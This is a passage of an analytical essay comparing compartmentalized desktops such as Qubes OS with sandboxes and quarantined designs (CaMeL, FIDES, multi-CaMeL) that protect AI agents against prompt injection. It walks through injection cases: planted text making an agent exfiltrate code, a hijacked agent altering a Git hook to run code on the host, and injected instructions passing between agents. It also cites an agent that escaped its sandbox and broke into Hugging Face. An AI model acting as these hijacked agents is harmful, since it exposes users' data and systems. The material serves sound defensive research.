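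The borders have to stay visible here because users can leak secrets by typing. Issa and colleagues explain that the intended users hold security clearances, have training and face penalties for exposing classified information. They would have to work with separate networks even without the compositor, so they, like SecureDrop's journalists, get a tool that reduces their work. Their willingness to use it is weak evidence that someone with an ordinary laptop would accept the same boundaries.

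Epstein's *Fifteen Years After TX* describes a multi-level prototype from around 1990 that let users paste from less secret windows into more secret ones. The Qubes developers recommend the opposite direction. The prototype's military rule stops secrets from leaking out, while the Qubes advice stops infections from getting in. Microsoft advised administrators not to let people copy from the normal browser into Application Guard's container, presumably also to prevent leaks. For someone worried about both leaks and infections, neither direction is always safe, so software can't settle every crossing with a rule about direction.

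The compositor was slow to reach production. Australia's Department of Defence had tried it by the time of the Computerworld article, but the Defence Science and Technology Group's *Secure computing device enhances productivity* (September 2021) reported that a production-ready version was not expected until the first half of 2022.

### Which part of the friction can go

| Design | Who draws the boundary | Who makes the crossings | What people give up |
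|---|---|---|---|
| Qubes OS | The user | Mostly the user | Time and attention |
| Bromium | Software, around each risky task | Software | Protection for programs it doesn't cover |
| Application Guard | An administrator | Nobody, unless the administrator allows it | Copying, printing, macros and add-ins |
| qOS | A security expert | Software | Protection for the user's own files |
| Polaris | The user, once per program | The user, by choosing a file | Linked files and some programs |
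| Desktop compositor | The organization's rules | The user, under a policy | The convenience of a single computer |

Bromium, Application Guard and qOS all opened risky files in a compartment automatically, with almost no effort from the user. Most of the work a Qubes user does to open an attachment in a disposable therefore comes from how Qubes OS works rather than from isolation itself.

Problems arise when data has to leave a compartment. Application Guard blocked the transfer by default, so people lost functions. qOS let programs use the user's files freely, so an attacker could too. Polaris came closest to avoiding this choice between losing functions and exposing files, because the user's ordinary actions showed which file the program needed. But it could work only with what the user had pointed at.

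Bromium, Application Guard and qOS also had an easier boundary to draw. They separated outside material from everything else, and software can often detect where a file came from. None of them would have spared Qubes users harder decisions, such as where to put the friend's email about both dinner and a contract.

Saving people work didn't guarantee that a product would last, either. Microsoft withdrew Application Guard, and Hewlett-Packard left Polaris as a research project even though its users barely noticed it. A computer manufacturer could install Bromium's technology on its laptops and use it to sell them, which may have mattered as much as the software's ease of use.

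## AI coding agents confined to virtual machines

An AI coding agent reads a project's files, edits them and runs commands. On an ordinary computer it has its user's full rights, like the viewer that opened the infected PDF. Some programmers therefore run the agent in a virtual machine and keep working outside it, on the host. This is probably the current use of AI agents that most resembles working on a compartmentalized desktop.

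Most coding agents protect the host by asking for approval before they do anything risky. Casperson, in *Sandboxing local AI Agents*, complains that they ask far too often and that the requests can be unintelligible. He built a virtual machine to protect the host instead, so that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can run inside it without asking. Programmers call running an agent without approvals "yolo mode", and metachris.dev's *Safe Yolo Mode* (2026) explains how to set up virtual machines for it on Linux servers.

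### Where the wall stands

A virtual machine isolates the agent from the host computer, while a quarantined design keeps untrusted text away from the planner, the model that decides what to do.

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to update a software library, and an attacker has planted text in the library's instructions that tells the agent to send out the project's source code.

An agent in a virtual machine still reads this text and may obey it. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison advises people to assume that anyone who gets text into a model controls which tools it uses next. The agent can't open its user's mail or saved passwords, which are outside the virtual machine, but it can read the source code inside and, if it has internet access, send that code to the attacker.

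In a quarantined design, the planner chooses the steps without reading the library's instructions. A quarantined model reads them and returns, for instance, the latest version number. Text planted in the instructions could make that number wrong, but it can't add a step that sends out the source code.

The virtual machine also limits the damage from accidents. If the agent misunderstands a request and deletes every file it can reach, files outside the virtual machine survive. Quarantining a model wouldn't prevent the deletion, since a planner can make a bad decision without reading anything hostile. A programmer could use both defences, since they address different problems.

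Either boundary could fail. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) cites a case in which an OpenAI agent system exploited a chain of flaws to escape its sandbox, reach the internet and break into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

### How many programmers use a sandbox

Prasakis built SideKernel, a virtual-machine sandbox for coding agents on Macs, as a student project at the Georgia Institute of Technology. He first ran an informal online survey, which 80 people answered. Of the 68 who used coding agents, 26 (38.2%) ran them in a sandbox, 7 (10.3%) had stopped doing so and 35 (51.5%) had never done so.

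He asked the 33 current and former sandbox users what had given them trouble. They could choose several answers, and these were the most common:

| Difficulty | Users | Kind of burden |
|---|---|---|
| Getting network connections to work | 8 | Mostly crossing |
| Setting up tools, settings and logins from scratch | 8 | Standing |
| Sharing files with the host | 7 | Crossing |
| Managing several sandboxes | 5 | Standing |
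| Installing the sandbox | 5 | Standing |
| Slowness | 4 | Standing |

Nine of the 26 current users reported no significant difficulties. In free-text answers, respondents asked for sandboxes that were "nearly invisible" and for a way to save a working setup and reuse it, much as Qubes OS does with templates.

Prasakis calls these results anecdotal. He recruited people through his professional contacts, a startup community in Zurich and Georgia Tech's online groups. A third of the agent users worked in security, so he expects real sandbox use to be considerably lower than 38.2%. Even a random sample of 68 people would give a 95% confidence interval of about 28% to 50%.

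The categories are also imprecise. Seven of the 35 people who had "never" used a sandbox said the one built into their agent was sufficient. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, found that Claude Code's built-in sandbox was optional in July 2026 and that OpenCode had none, so some of the seven may have been relying on protection they hadn't switched on. Among the 26 current users, seven ran Nono, which restricts a program through the operating system rather than a virtual machine.

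Friction may explain why people stopped using sandboxes, since six of the seven former users said the security benefit wasn't worth the effort. But if all seven had continued, the share of agent users with a sandbox would have risen only from 38% to 49%. Most agent users without a sandbox had never tried one. Of these 35, 21 (60%) had never considered a sandbox, 11 knew of no good options and 9 (25.7%) thought the benefit wasn't worth the effort for their work. Only four had looked into sandboxes and found them too difficult. As with Qubes OS, the trouble of crossing boundaries can't directly deter people who have never used the system that imposes them.

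No larger survey appears to have measured sandbox use. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), which surveyed 1,100 developers and other professionals in late April, comes closest but gives no figure for sandboxes. In it, 63% of respondents said they rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot, and 60% said they block agents from making system changes without approval. Someone who supervises an agent closely has less need of a virtual machine, so not using one isn't necessarily careless.

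### Comparing five sandboxes

SideKernel runs Claude Code in a microVM, a small virtual machine with a stripped-down Linux kernel. The user types one command in a project folder, and the agent starts inside the microVM with access to that folder.

Prasakis compared it with four other microVM sandboxes. One was Docker Sandboxes, from a company whose software many developers use to package and run programs. Docker (2026) announced the microVM version on 30 January. Prasakis turned the most common complaints from his survey into 23 tests, each of which a sandbox either passed or failed:

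| Sandbox | Files and clipboard (9 tests) | Networking (5) | Setup (9) | Total (23) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docker Sandboxes | 6 | 5 | 8 | 19 |
| SideKernel | 8 | 3 | 8 | 19 |
| Microsandbox | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| Shuru | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| SmolVM | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |

Two tests concerned the clipboard. In one, the tester copied an image on the host and tried to paste it into the sandboxed Claude session, as a user might to show the agent a screenshot of a bug. In the other, he copied text from the session and tried to paste it on the host. Only SideKernel passed either test. Its users copy and paste as usual, without the extra key presses that Qubes OS requires.

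This shared clipboard probably creates a security risk, though Prasakis lists none. A hijacked agent could offer the user a harmful command to copy, and the user might paste it into a terminal on the host. If the agent can also read the host's clipboard without waiting for a paste, it could obtain a password meant for another program.

The file-transfer test checked whether the agent could get a file from outside the shared folder. In SideKernel, the user drags the file into the session or asks Claude to get it. Claude then requests the file, and the user approves the transfer in a dialog on the host. In Polaris, choosing a file was enough to grant access to it. SideKernel needs the dialog because the request comes from the agent, and a hijacked agent could request a file that nobody had dragged in.

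With Docker Sandboxes, Microsandbox and SmolVM, the user has to open another terminal, remember the sandbox's name and type a copy command. Prasakis's full definition of the test rules out commands on the host, yet he marked all three as passing. If he had applied it strictly, Docker Sandboxes would have scored 18 and the other two 11, leaving SideKernel alone in first place, so the inconsistency helped his competitors.

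None of the five passed a test of whether a program watching a file from inside the sandbox notices when the user edits that file on the host. Many development tools watch files this way so they can rebuild a project after each save, so the failure could be a regular nuisance.

Prasakis was testing his own product, using tests he had designed, while he was still improving it. He fixed the criteria in advance and used pass or fail to keep his impressions out of the scores. But pass-or-fail scoring gives a feature the same point whether it takes one action or six, and counts a rarely used feature as much as a daily one. He took notes on the effort involved but didn't time anything or watch other people use the sandboxes. The scores show which features exist, so 19 against 12 doesn't mean that two of the products are 50% easier to use.

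### Conveniences that loosen the wall

Docker states in its documentation that when the user shares a project folder directly, there is no boundary between the agent's edits and the files on the host, although it advertises in *Why MicroVMs* that its sandboxes leave the agent "no path back to the host".

SideKernel shares the current folder this way by default. The programmer can edit the same files as the agent and never has to copy anything, but the agent can read, change or destroy everything in the folder. It may also be able to get out of the virtual machine:

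1. Planted text takes control of the agent.
2. The agent changes a Git hook, a script in the project folder that the version-control program Git runs automatically.
3. The programmer saves a new version of the project with Git on the host.
4. Git runs the changed script there, with the programmer's full rights.

The attacker doesn't need a flaw in the hypervisor, because the programmer's own computer runs the code. Docker's *Security model* warns about hooks and other files that run during normal work, such as build files and editor settings. People may not notice changes to these files. One developer wrote on Docker's blog that they had checked only whether an agent's work succeeded and would probably miss an altered hook.

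OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, blocks this route. According to *Harness Engineering*, it makes Git's folder read-only even when the agent may write to everything around it. But the program the agent is building can also be dangerous. A developer at yieldcode.blog worried that Claude Code could slip in a command that would delete the home folder when somebody ran the finished application on the host.

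Docker Sandboxes can give the agent its own copy of the project, which is stricter than sharing a folder. Git doesn't transfer hooks between copies, but it would transfer altered build files with the rest of the work. The programmer therefore has to fetch the changes and read them before running anything, a boundary crossing that the shared folder had avoided.

Testing a website creates another opening. If the site runs in the virtual machine, the programmer's browser can't reach it until something forwards a port, connecting a numbered network address on the host to the program inside. SideKernel detects new ports and forwards them automatically, so a malicious agent can offer its own services on the host, perhaps a web page that imitates a tool the programmer trusts. Docker Sandboxes forwards a port only when the user gives a command, while Microsandbox, Shuru and SmolVM need the port specified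 before they start. Those choices are safer but cause the networking trouble that people complained about in the survey.

Internet access matters most for the project's secrets. SideKernel has a switch that blocks all connections except those to Claude's own service, and the user must approve turning access back on. Unlike the other four, it can't make an exception for one more website. The University of Cambridge advises developers to block connections by default, then widen access deliberately, which still requires someone to decide which sites the agent needs.

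Some convenient ways of handling passwords and keys don't weaken protection. SideKernel keeps Claude's login on the host and adds it to the agent's requests after they leave the virtual machine, and Docker describes a similar arrangement. The user doesn't have to log in again, and the agent never receives the key, though a hijacked agent could presumably still use it, as with Split GPG. Casperson instead passes the key into his virtual machine and admits that the agent could steal it. He also lets the agent use many functions of his code editor on the host. He says he put convenience first in both cases.

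### What the setup takes

*Sandboxing coding agents* (Lee, 2026) describes in detail how Lee set up Docker Sandboxes. He creates a signing key that only agents use and writes a script to keep his normal key out of the agents' reach. For each project, he creates a GitHub access token limited to that project. He then makes two copies of the project and a sandbox for each, so that two agents can work at once, and configures both.

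Lee calls this "a lot of setup" but says he has to do it only once per project. Before each session, he runs the script, unlocks the key and opens the sandbox. In his test, the agent changed a file, signed the change and submitted it for review in 30 seconds without asking for permission. He then reviewed the work on GitHub.

So nearly all of his burden is fixed overhead. If, hypothetically, setup took an hour and each avoided approval saved five seconds, the sandbox would make up the setup time after 720 avoided approvals. This estimate leaves out the time an agent sits idle waiting for an answer.

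Users can also make mistakes in the setup. According to Lee, Docker instructs users to store one GitHub login for all their sandboxes. He advises against this because it would give every agent access to the whole account.

In *Ask HN*, m-hodges asked how people sandbox their agents. A developer called netcoyote described building two tools for the Mac, one that runs the agent in a virtual machine and another that runs it in a user account with few rights. Netcoyote mostly uses the account because it is easier to set up and needs fewer resources than the virtual machine.

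Some people use a virtual machine for more than security. The developer behind domenic.me keeps one on an always-on home desktop and reaches the agents in it from a laptop or phone. People with this setup might keep it even if they weren't worried about attacks.

### Coding agents on Qubes OS

Qubes users can already run an agent in a virtual machine. In the forum thread *How can i securly(albeit comparatively) use Claude , Claude code on QubesOs?*, a newcomer who needed Claude Code for work feared that installing it would undo the effort of setting up the system. One member answered that any damage would stay within the agent's qube, but that the data there would still be open to prompt injection. Others suggested a separate template for the agent's software or a separate network connection.

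A programmer can also keep the code editor, a test browser and the agent in the same qube. The three programs can then share files, ports and a clipboard without crossing a boundary, and an altered Git hook runs inside the qube. Much of the friction in Prasakis's survey arises because the programmer and the agent work on opposite sides of a boundary. But this works only if the qube contains nothing else the programmer wants to protect.

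An agent that works across several qubes is harder to contain. *A Reasonably Secure Agentic System*, another forum thread, proposes putting OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent, in a qube with internet access but no private data. The agent would send requests to a script in dom0, which could open a web page in one qube or install a program in another. A policy would allow read-only requests and ask the user about those that make changes. Another member objected that reading isn't always safe, since a file might contain passwords.

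The proposed script has a more basic flaw. It checks the type of request and the name of the target qube, but not the accompanying web address or search term. A hijacked agent could hide a command in a web address, and the script would pass it to the target qube, which would run it. If the policy asked the user first, its standard dialog would name only the agent's qube and dom0, not the target qube or the hidden command.

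## Quarantined models: how they work and what they cost in tasks and tokens

Quarantined designs keep untrusted text away from the planner. Their compartments are separate conversations with language models, and ordinary software carries values between them.

### Two models and a controller

Willison (2023) proposed the basic design in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. A controller, a normal program between the planner and the quarantined model, runs tools for the planner and stores the results in variables.

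Suppose the user asks for a summary of their latest email:

1. The planner tells the controller to fetch the email, and the controller stores it as `$VAR1`.
2. The planner requests a summary of `$VAR1` without seeing what the variable contains.
3. The controller gives the email to the quarantined model and stores the summary as `$VAR2`.
4. The planner tells the controller to show `$VAR2` to the user.

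If the email contains an instruction to delete the mailbox, the instruction may affect the quarantined model, but that model can only write text. The planner never reads that text, so the instruction can't affect the planner.

Willison allows one exception, when the quarantined model has to choose from a fixed list such as "invoice", "complaint" or "other". The controller can then check that the answer is on the list and pass it to the planner. Planted text could still cause a wrong choice, but it couldn't add a new instruction.

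He called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single programming mistake that lets untrusted text reach the planner undoes the protection. Separating the models also can't stop a manipulated summary from persuading the user to copy private data into an attacker's website.

### CaMeL follows each value to its destination

The dual-model pattern protects the choice of steps but not the values used in them. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., Google DeepMind, 2025) identifies this flaw and presents a system called CaMeL to fix it. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains the paper's main example, in which a user asks the agent to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting. The meeting notes contain both the document's name and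 Bob's email address.

CaMeL's planner turns the request into a program in a restricted form of Python before anything opens the notes. This illustration follows the style of a shorter program that Willison prints for a similar request:

```
notes    = find_meeting_notes("Bob")
doc_name = ask_quarantined("Which document did Bob request?", notes)
address  = ask_quarantined("What is Bob's email address?", notes)
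document = fetch_document(doc_name)
send_email(recipient=address, attachment=document)
```

A special interpreter runs the program and attaches labels to each value. The labels record where the value came from and who may read it. Here are the crossings that the program makes:

| Line | What crosses a boundary | What the labels record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The notes leave storage and enter the interpreter | The text comes from the notes |
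| 2 | The notes go to the quarantined model, and a document name comes back | The name depends on the notes |
| 3 | The notes go to the quarantined model again, and an address comes back | The address depends on the notes |
| 4 | The name goes to the document store, and the document comes back | Who may read the document, and that the notes determined the choice |
| 5 | The document leaves by email | The interpreter checks the policy first |

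That makes eight crossings, counting each trip to the quarantined model or the document store as two, and the user makes none of them by hand.

Suppose an attacker has added a false address for Bob to the notes. Under the dual-model pattern, the quarantined model might return that address, and the agent would send the document there. In CaMeL, the policy can require that everyone who receives a document is allowed to read it. The attacker isn't, so the interpreter blocks the email or prompts the user. The check resembles a qrexec policy on Qubes OS, but it also depends on where each value came from.

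Bob may not be on the list of permitted readers either, since he had to ask for the document. If he isn't, the policy would block his honest request for the same reason it blocks the attack. Someone also has to write and update these policies. Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades, says he has trouble thinking them through.

### FIDES lets the planner see trusted data

CaMeL's planner has to write its program before it receives any data. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a more flexible system from Microsoft. Its planner chooses one step at a time and receives the results that the system treats as trusted.

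FIDES labels data in two ways. An integrity label marks it as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label lists the people who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result is untrusted if either piece was, and only people who could read both pieces may read the result. If the bookkeeper and a client may read an email, and the bookkeeper and her manager may read a ledger, then only the bookkeeper may read a summary of both:

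**{bookkeeper, client} ∩ {bookkeeper, manager} = {bookkeeper}**

Before each tool runs, FIDES checks the labels against a policy. One basic rule allows actions with consequences, such as a payment, only if no untrusted data influenced them. Another allows data to be sent out only if every recipient has permission to read it. The policy can be looser for some parts of an action. For example, it may allow untrusted text in the body of a message but require the recipient's name to come from a trusted source.

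The labels also determine what the planner sees. If a tool returns an email with a trusted date and an untrusted body, the planner sees the date and gets a variable in place of the body. It can pass the variable to another tool or to a quarantined model. It can also read the text in the variable, but everything it decides afterwards counts as untrusted, so the policy may block actions the planner still needs to take.

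To avoid this, the planner can limit the quarantined model's answer to very few possible values. Suppose the user wants the agent to check three emails and create a calendar entry if one of them contains a meeting request. The planner has the quarantined model check for a request and accepts only yes or no. If the answer is yes, the planner has it extract the date and participants into a variable, which goes straight to the calendar. The planner receives at most one bit from the emails, which is too little to contain an instruction. An attacker could still make the agent create an unwanted entry.

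CaMeL fixes all the possible steps in advance, and untrusted data can only select among branches already in the program. FIDES can change its plan as trusted results arrive. It can also read untrusted text when the rest of the task needs no sensitive action, whereas CaMeL's planner never receives that text.

### How many tasks the agents lose

AgentDojo is a benchmark that gives agents 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings and plants attacks in the data they read. Costa and colleagues ran FIDES on it with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. They also sorted the tasks by whether untrusted data had to influence the choice of steps. The last column below adds up the tasks where it didn't, which FIDES should be able to complete if its planner makes no mistakes:

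| Setting | Tasks | Completed without a defence | Completed by FIDES with policy checks | Possible with a fixed choice of steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 40 | 75.0% | 59.0% | 95.0% |
| Travel | 20 | 70.0% | 41.0% | 90.0% |
| Banking | 16 | 98.8% | 52.5% | 56.2% |
| Slack | 21 | 93.3% | 47.6% | 57.1% |

In tests without attacks, the agent completed an average of 84% of tasks across the four settings with no defence and 50% with FIDES.

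The paper's summary figures use different baselines and look much better. FIDES's completion rate was 8 percentage points higher than a basic agent's when both were subject to policy checks. The paper also reports a loss of only 6.3% compared with a basic agent, using a stronger model, o1, with the policy checks switched off. FIDES let 21 attacks through without those checks, compared with 152 for the basic agent, and stopped every attack the policies were meant to stop when the checks were on.

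Costa and colleagues say most of the failures they inspected were intended. This is consistent with the banking and Slack results, where FIDES completed nearly as many tasks as its design allows. Many banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. A defence against prompt injection should prevent this, and better planning would not make it safe.

In the workspace and travel settings, FIDES completed far fewer tasks than its design allows, mainly because of the planner, which confused variable names or made unnecessary calls. In one Slack task, it fetched a list of channels even though the user had already named the channel, and the untrusted list then restricted what it could do. With o1, the share of travel tasks completed rose from 41% to 68%. Some of the remaining failures are ordinary mistakes, since GPT-4o failed at least a quarter of the tasks in these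 two settings even without a defence.

The last column isn't a strict limit. In one banking task, the agent had to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The planner could see the amounts but not the descriptions. It guessed from one large amount that a transaction was suspicious, and changed the password without reading any untrusted text. AgentDojo counted this as a success.

Policy checks reduce CaMeL's task completion too. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) ran CaMeL three times on each of AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks. With the checks off, CaMeL completed 32 of 48 runs using GPT-5.2 and 34 using MiMo-v2.5. With the checks on, it completed 18 with each model. The identical result suggests that the policy mattered more than the planner, though with only 16 tasks the 95% confidence interval for that completion rate runs from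 about 11% to 64%. These figures compare CaMeL with and without its checks, so they don't show how many fewer tasks it completes than an agent with no defence.

Garby and colleagues' own agent, Randori, completed 36 of the 48 runs with GPT-5.2 while its checks were on. It does this through endorsement, which lets the planner decide in advance that the program may treat a particular untrusted value as trusted. If the user asks the agent to pay the bill in a certain file, the planner can endorse the account number before anything opens the file. When they disabled endorsement, completed runs fell from 36 to 30 with Qwen3.7-plus and from 31 to 26 with MiMo-v2.5.

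Endorsement also lets some attacks through. Attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 attacked runs, both with a file in which the attacker had replaced the payment instructions. Without endorsement, Randori blocked that attack, but it also couldn't follow legitimate payment instructions in a file.

### Tokens and waiting time

Language models process text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and providers usually charge by the token. According to Costa and colleagues, questions to the quarantined model slow FIDES down and increase its token use. They hadn't optimized FIDES, and suggest asking several questions at once.

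A rough calculation shows where the extra tokens come from. At every step, an ordinary agent sends its model the whole conversation so far, including any emails it has opened. Suppose it has to summarize three emails and post the summary on Slack. Its instructions take 2,000 tokens, and the three emails take 3,000 in total. It calls the model once to request the emails (2,000 tokens), once to write and post the summary (5,000), and once to finish (5,000). The model reads 12,000 tokens in all, ignoring short messages.

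FIDES needs four calls to the planner and one to the quarantined model. If explaining the variables adds 1,000 tokens to the instructions, the planner reads 4 × 3,000 = 12,000 tokens and the quarantined model reads the 3,000 tokens of email. The total is 15,000 tokens, 25% more than the other agent uses, with five calls instead of three. The difference shrinks as the emails get longer, because only the quarantined model reads them, and only once. With these invented figures, the two agents would use the same number of tokens if the emails were 6,000 tokens long in total.

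CaMeL's planner can write the whole program in one call, but it needs the format of every tool's results beforehand. If the program fails, the planner has to write another, so token use depends heavily on how often the first attempt works. Debenedetti and colleagues suggest using a smaller model for the quarantined work, since finding an address in some notes is easier than writing a program. That model could run on the user's computer, which would also keep private files away from the company that provides the planner.

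### Several agents and checks before running

Some systems divide a task among several agents. Willison warned in 2023 that one model's output could carry a planted instruction to another. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) showed that this can happen even when CaMeL protects every agent.

In their test, a user asked a coordinating agent to summarize some job applications and send the summary to a colleague on Slack. An attacker had planted an instruction in the applicant database:

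1. A database agent fetched the applications. Its planner never saw them.
2. The coordinating agent had a quarantined model summarize the applications. Its planner never saw them either.
3. The coordinating agent put the summary into its request to a third agent, which sends messages.
4. The third agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its planner read the planted instruction and also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

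The boundaries inside each agent had worked, but the untrusted text became trusted when it crossed from one agent to the next. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this with multi-CaMeL, which sends instructions and data separately. The interpreter rejects any instruction that contains or depends on a tool's output, and the receiving planner gets the data only as variables.

They then divided AgentDojo's tools among several agents and measured how many tasks the system completed without attacks. None of these runs used security policies, so the losses come only from separating the planners from the data:

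| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, without tasks it refused | 91.1% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% |

The results are more mixed than Peters-Gill and colleagues suggest when they call the loss modest for the strongest models. With multi-CaMeL, Fable 5 lost about 7 percentage points on this benchmark and GPT-5.5 lost about 21. On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, GPT-5.5 lost only 8 points but Fable 5 lost about 20. Both still did far better than GPT-4.1, which lost more than half of its completed tasks on AgentDojo, so better planners do seem to recover much of the loss.

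Most of the failures occurred because the planner had to write the whole program before seeing any data. An ordinary agent can add a step after an unexpected result, but CaMeL can take only the steps already in its program. In several AssetOpsBench runs, an agent couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby dates instead, and the program continued without accounting for the change.

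Against GPT-4.1, 36.1% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.5% with CaMeL in each agent, and none with multi-CaMeL. No attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without a defence, so adding CaMeL lost a fifth of its tasks on this benchmark for no measured gain in security. But the benchmark's attacks were fixed. Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a large public competition in which attackers who could adapt succeeded against every leading model. Whether the protection is worth the lost tasks therefore depends on how determined the attacker is.

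Other systems check an agent's code before it runs. Garby and colleagues' TypeGuard uses the type system of the programming language Haskell to reject code that would send data to a forbidden place, so a developer can see the violation in advance. But checking early doesn't make more tasks possible. On AgentDojo's Slack tasks, TypeGuard completed 15 of 21 without policies and 8 with them, while CaMeL completed 7 with policies. TypeGuard's developers say many of these tasks need transfers that no secure policy would allow.

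Agents that operate a computer through its screen are a harder case, because the right next click depends on what appears. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) extends the approach to them. Peters-Gill and colleagues borrow its term "branch steering" for attacks in which untrusted data pushes a program into the wrong one of its prepared branches. A program for using a screen presumably needs many branches, which gives an attacker more to choose from.

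All these results come from research systems, and there is little evidence that many people rely on a quarantined agent in their daily work. Microsoft has published FIDES's code with a tutorial. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents* (2025) applies related designs to ten possible uses, including operating system assistants and software engineering agents. Archestra, which makes software for AI agents, discusses the dual-model pattern in a post about its attempts to stop prompt injection.

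### What still gets through

Planted text can always make the quarantined model return a false value, and labels don't reveal this because they record only where a value came from. Costa and colleagues describe an email that makes the model write an empty summary. In the example with Bob, altered notes could make the agent send him the wrong document, which would violate the policy only if he weren't allowed to read it.

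A false value can also contain a secret. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) assumes that an attacker may control how the quarantined model's answer depends on everything in the question. If the planner includes a bank balance in a question about an email, the answer could encode the balance. The planner should therefore pass on only the data needed to answer the question, and the answer must keep the labels of everything that went into it.

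The planner can also let the quarantined model's output control the steps. When Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL without policies on a task that required following a file's instructions, the planner wrote a program that could carry out whatever instructions the file contained. The quarantined model still had no tools, but its answers determined which tools the program used.

Other leaks come from the software that tracks the labels. Suppose a program starts with a public note and changes it only if a secret bank balance is low. If the balance is high, the program skips the change, and CaMeL's interpreter leaves the note labelled as public. Anyone who receives the unchanged note can work out that the balance is high. Computer scientists have known about this kind of leak since the 1970s.

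A refusal that depends on a secret can also leak information about it. One refusal leaks at most one bit, which may not matter, but Garby and colleagues point out that CaMeL retries failed programs from outside the part that tracks labels, so an attacker might get many such answers. Twenty of them could distinguish about a million (2²⁰) possible values. Multi-CaMeL prevents these repeated leaks by not retrying, but its interpreter still has the problem with skipped branches.

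Garby and colleagues built Randori in LLMbda, a small programming language with built-in label tracking. They proved, and checked by computer, that programs in the language don't leak in these ways, except through values the planner endorses and whether a program finishes. The proof covers programs a model writes while the agent is running. The guarantee still depends on developers labelling the data correctly and putting checks on every sensitive tool.

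Dongol asks a narrower question: whether prompt injection lets an attacker learn anything the task wouldn't have revealed anyway. If a user lets an assistant send their free hours to anyone who asks for a meeting, an attacker can learn them by asking for one, so a planted instruction that gets the assistant to reveal the same hours doesn't count as a new leak. Dongol compares each agent with an imaginary one that follows the same plan but never obeys untrusted text.

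Even an approval can leak private information under this test. In one of Dongol's examples, the user approves the exact wording of a reply, and a planted instruction tries to send a private value instead. The software blocks that message unless the value matches the approved reply, in which case the message leaves one step early. An attacker who can measure the timing learns whether the value matched. The leak is tiny in most settings, but it shows how much a proof depends on what the attacker can observe.

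Dongol also notes that software would pass the test if it refused every action. A proof of security therefore has to come with a count of the tasks the agent can still do.

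## Whether quarantined agents burden their users at every crossing

Quarantined agents and Qubes OS both keep untrusted material behind a boundary. Few people use Qubes OS, and someone might expect the agents to do no better, for these reasons:

1. To do useful work, an agent has to let untrusted material influence what it does.
2. In a quarantined design, each such influence is a crossing.
3. Each crossing costs the user something.
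4. The cost recurs, and better engineering doesn't remove it.
5. People who don't feel targeted abandon tools with such costs.

If all five claims are true, few people will keep using a quarantined agent. If any of them is false, the agents could still fail for other reasons, but the history of Qubes OS would be a poor guide to whether they will.

### What untrusted material has to decide

An office agent that ignored everything strangers wrote would be of little use. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes ten possible agents. Seven read emails, reviews, files or other material that an attacker could have written. The other three are chatbots for which the main danger is the user's own messages.

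However, untrusted data can influence an agent without determining its steps, for example by supplying a value such as the date of a meeting. Figures from Costa and colleagues imply that untrusted data has to determine the steps in only 20 of the 97 tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think it very unlikely that an email and calendar assistant's choice and order of actions should depend on untrusted data. This is less clear in one of their own examples, where the user tells the assistant to reply to an email with the information the sender is requesting. The assistant can always search the mailbox, write a reply and send it, in that order, but the sender decides what it searches for and therefore which private information it sends.

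Researchers wrote AgentDojo's tasks, so the share could be quite different in real use. The first claim looks right about values but is wrong about steps for most of these tasks.

### Whether each influence is a crossing

This claim is close to true by definition. CaMeL's program for sending Bob his document, for instance, made eight crossings.

Careful labelling can make some crossings unnecessary. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested an agent on simulated GitLab and Reddit websites. They hid user-posted text from the agent's planner but left the buttons and text boxes visible, so the agent could add a comment or upvote a post without the planner reading anything untrusted.

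Some influence also crosses unchecked. In a test by Peters-Gill and colleagues, planted text passed between agents, but this was a flaw that multi-CaMeL repaired.

So the second claim holds for a system that works as intended. But we can infer little from it about the burden on users, because one crossing may carry a single date and another a list of ten jobs.

### Who pays for a crossing

Most crossings on Qubes OS require the user's action and attention. In a quarantined agent, software makes the crossings, so the user doesn't have to do anything until a policy requires their decision. They do pay for extra computation and may wait longer.

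Kolluri and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, measured how often that would happen. They ran four agents on AgentDojo:

- The basic agent asks before every action with consequences, much as GitHub's coding assistant Copilot does.
- The basic agent with labels asks only when an action fails a policy check.
- FIDES also hides untrusted text from its planner.
- Prudentia, the researchers' own design, adds to FIDES a planner that knows the policies.

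Prudentia's planner can see which tools have consequences and whether its own context is still trusted, so it can look for steps that will pass the checks. Before it reads hidden text, it must state why it needs to and list its next steps. It can also prompt the user to endorse the text as trusted.

These are the averages of five runs with GPT-5. The last column divides the approvals by the number of completed tasks:

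| Agent | Tasks completed | Completed without approval | Total approvals | Approvals per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 72.3% | 35.1% | 52.0 | 0.74 |
| Basic with labels | 72.3% | 43.4% | 40.4 | 0.58 |
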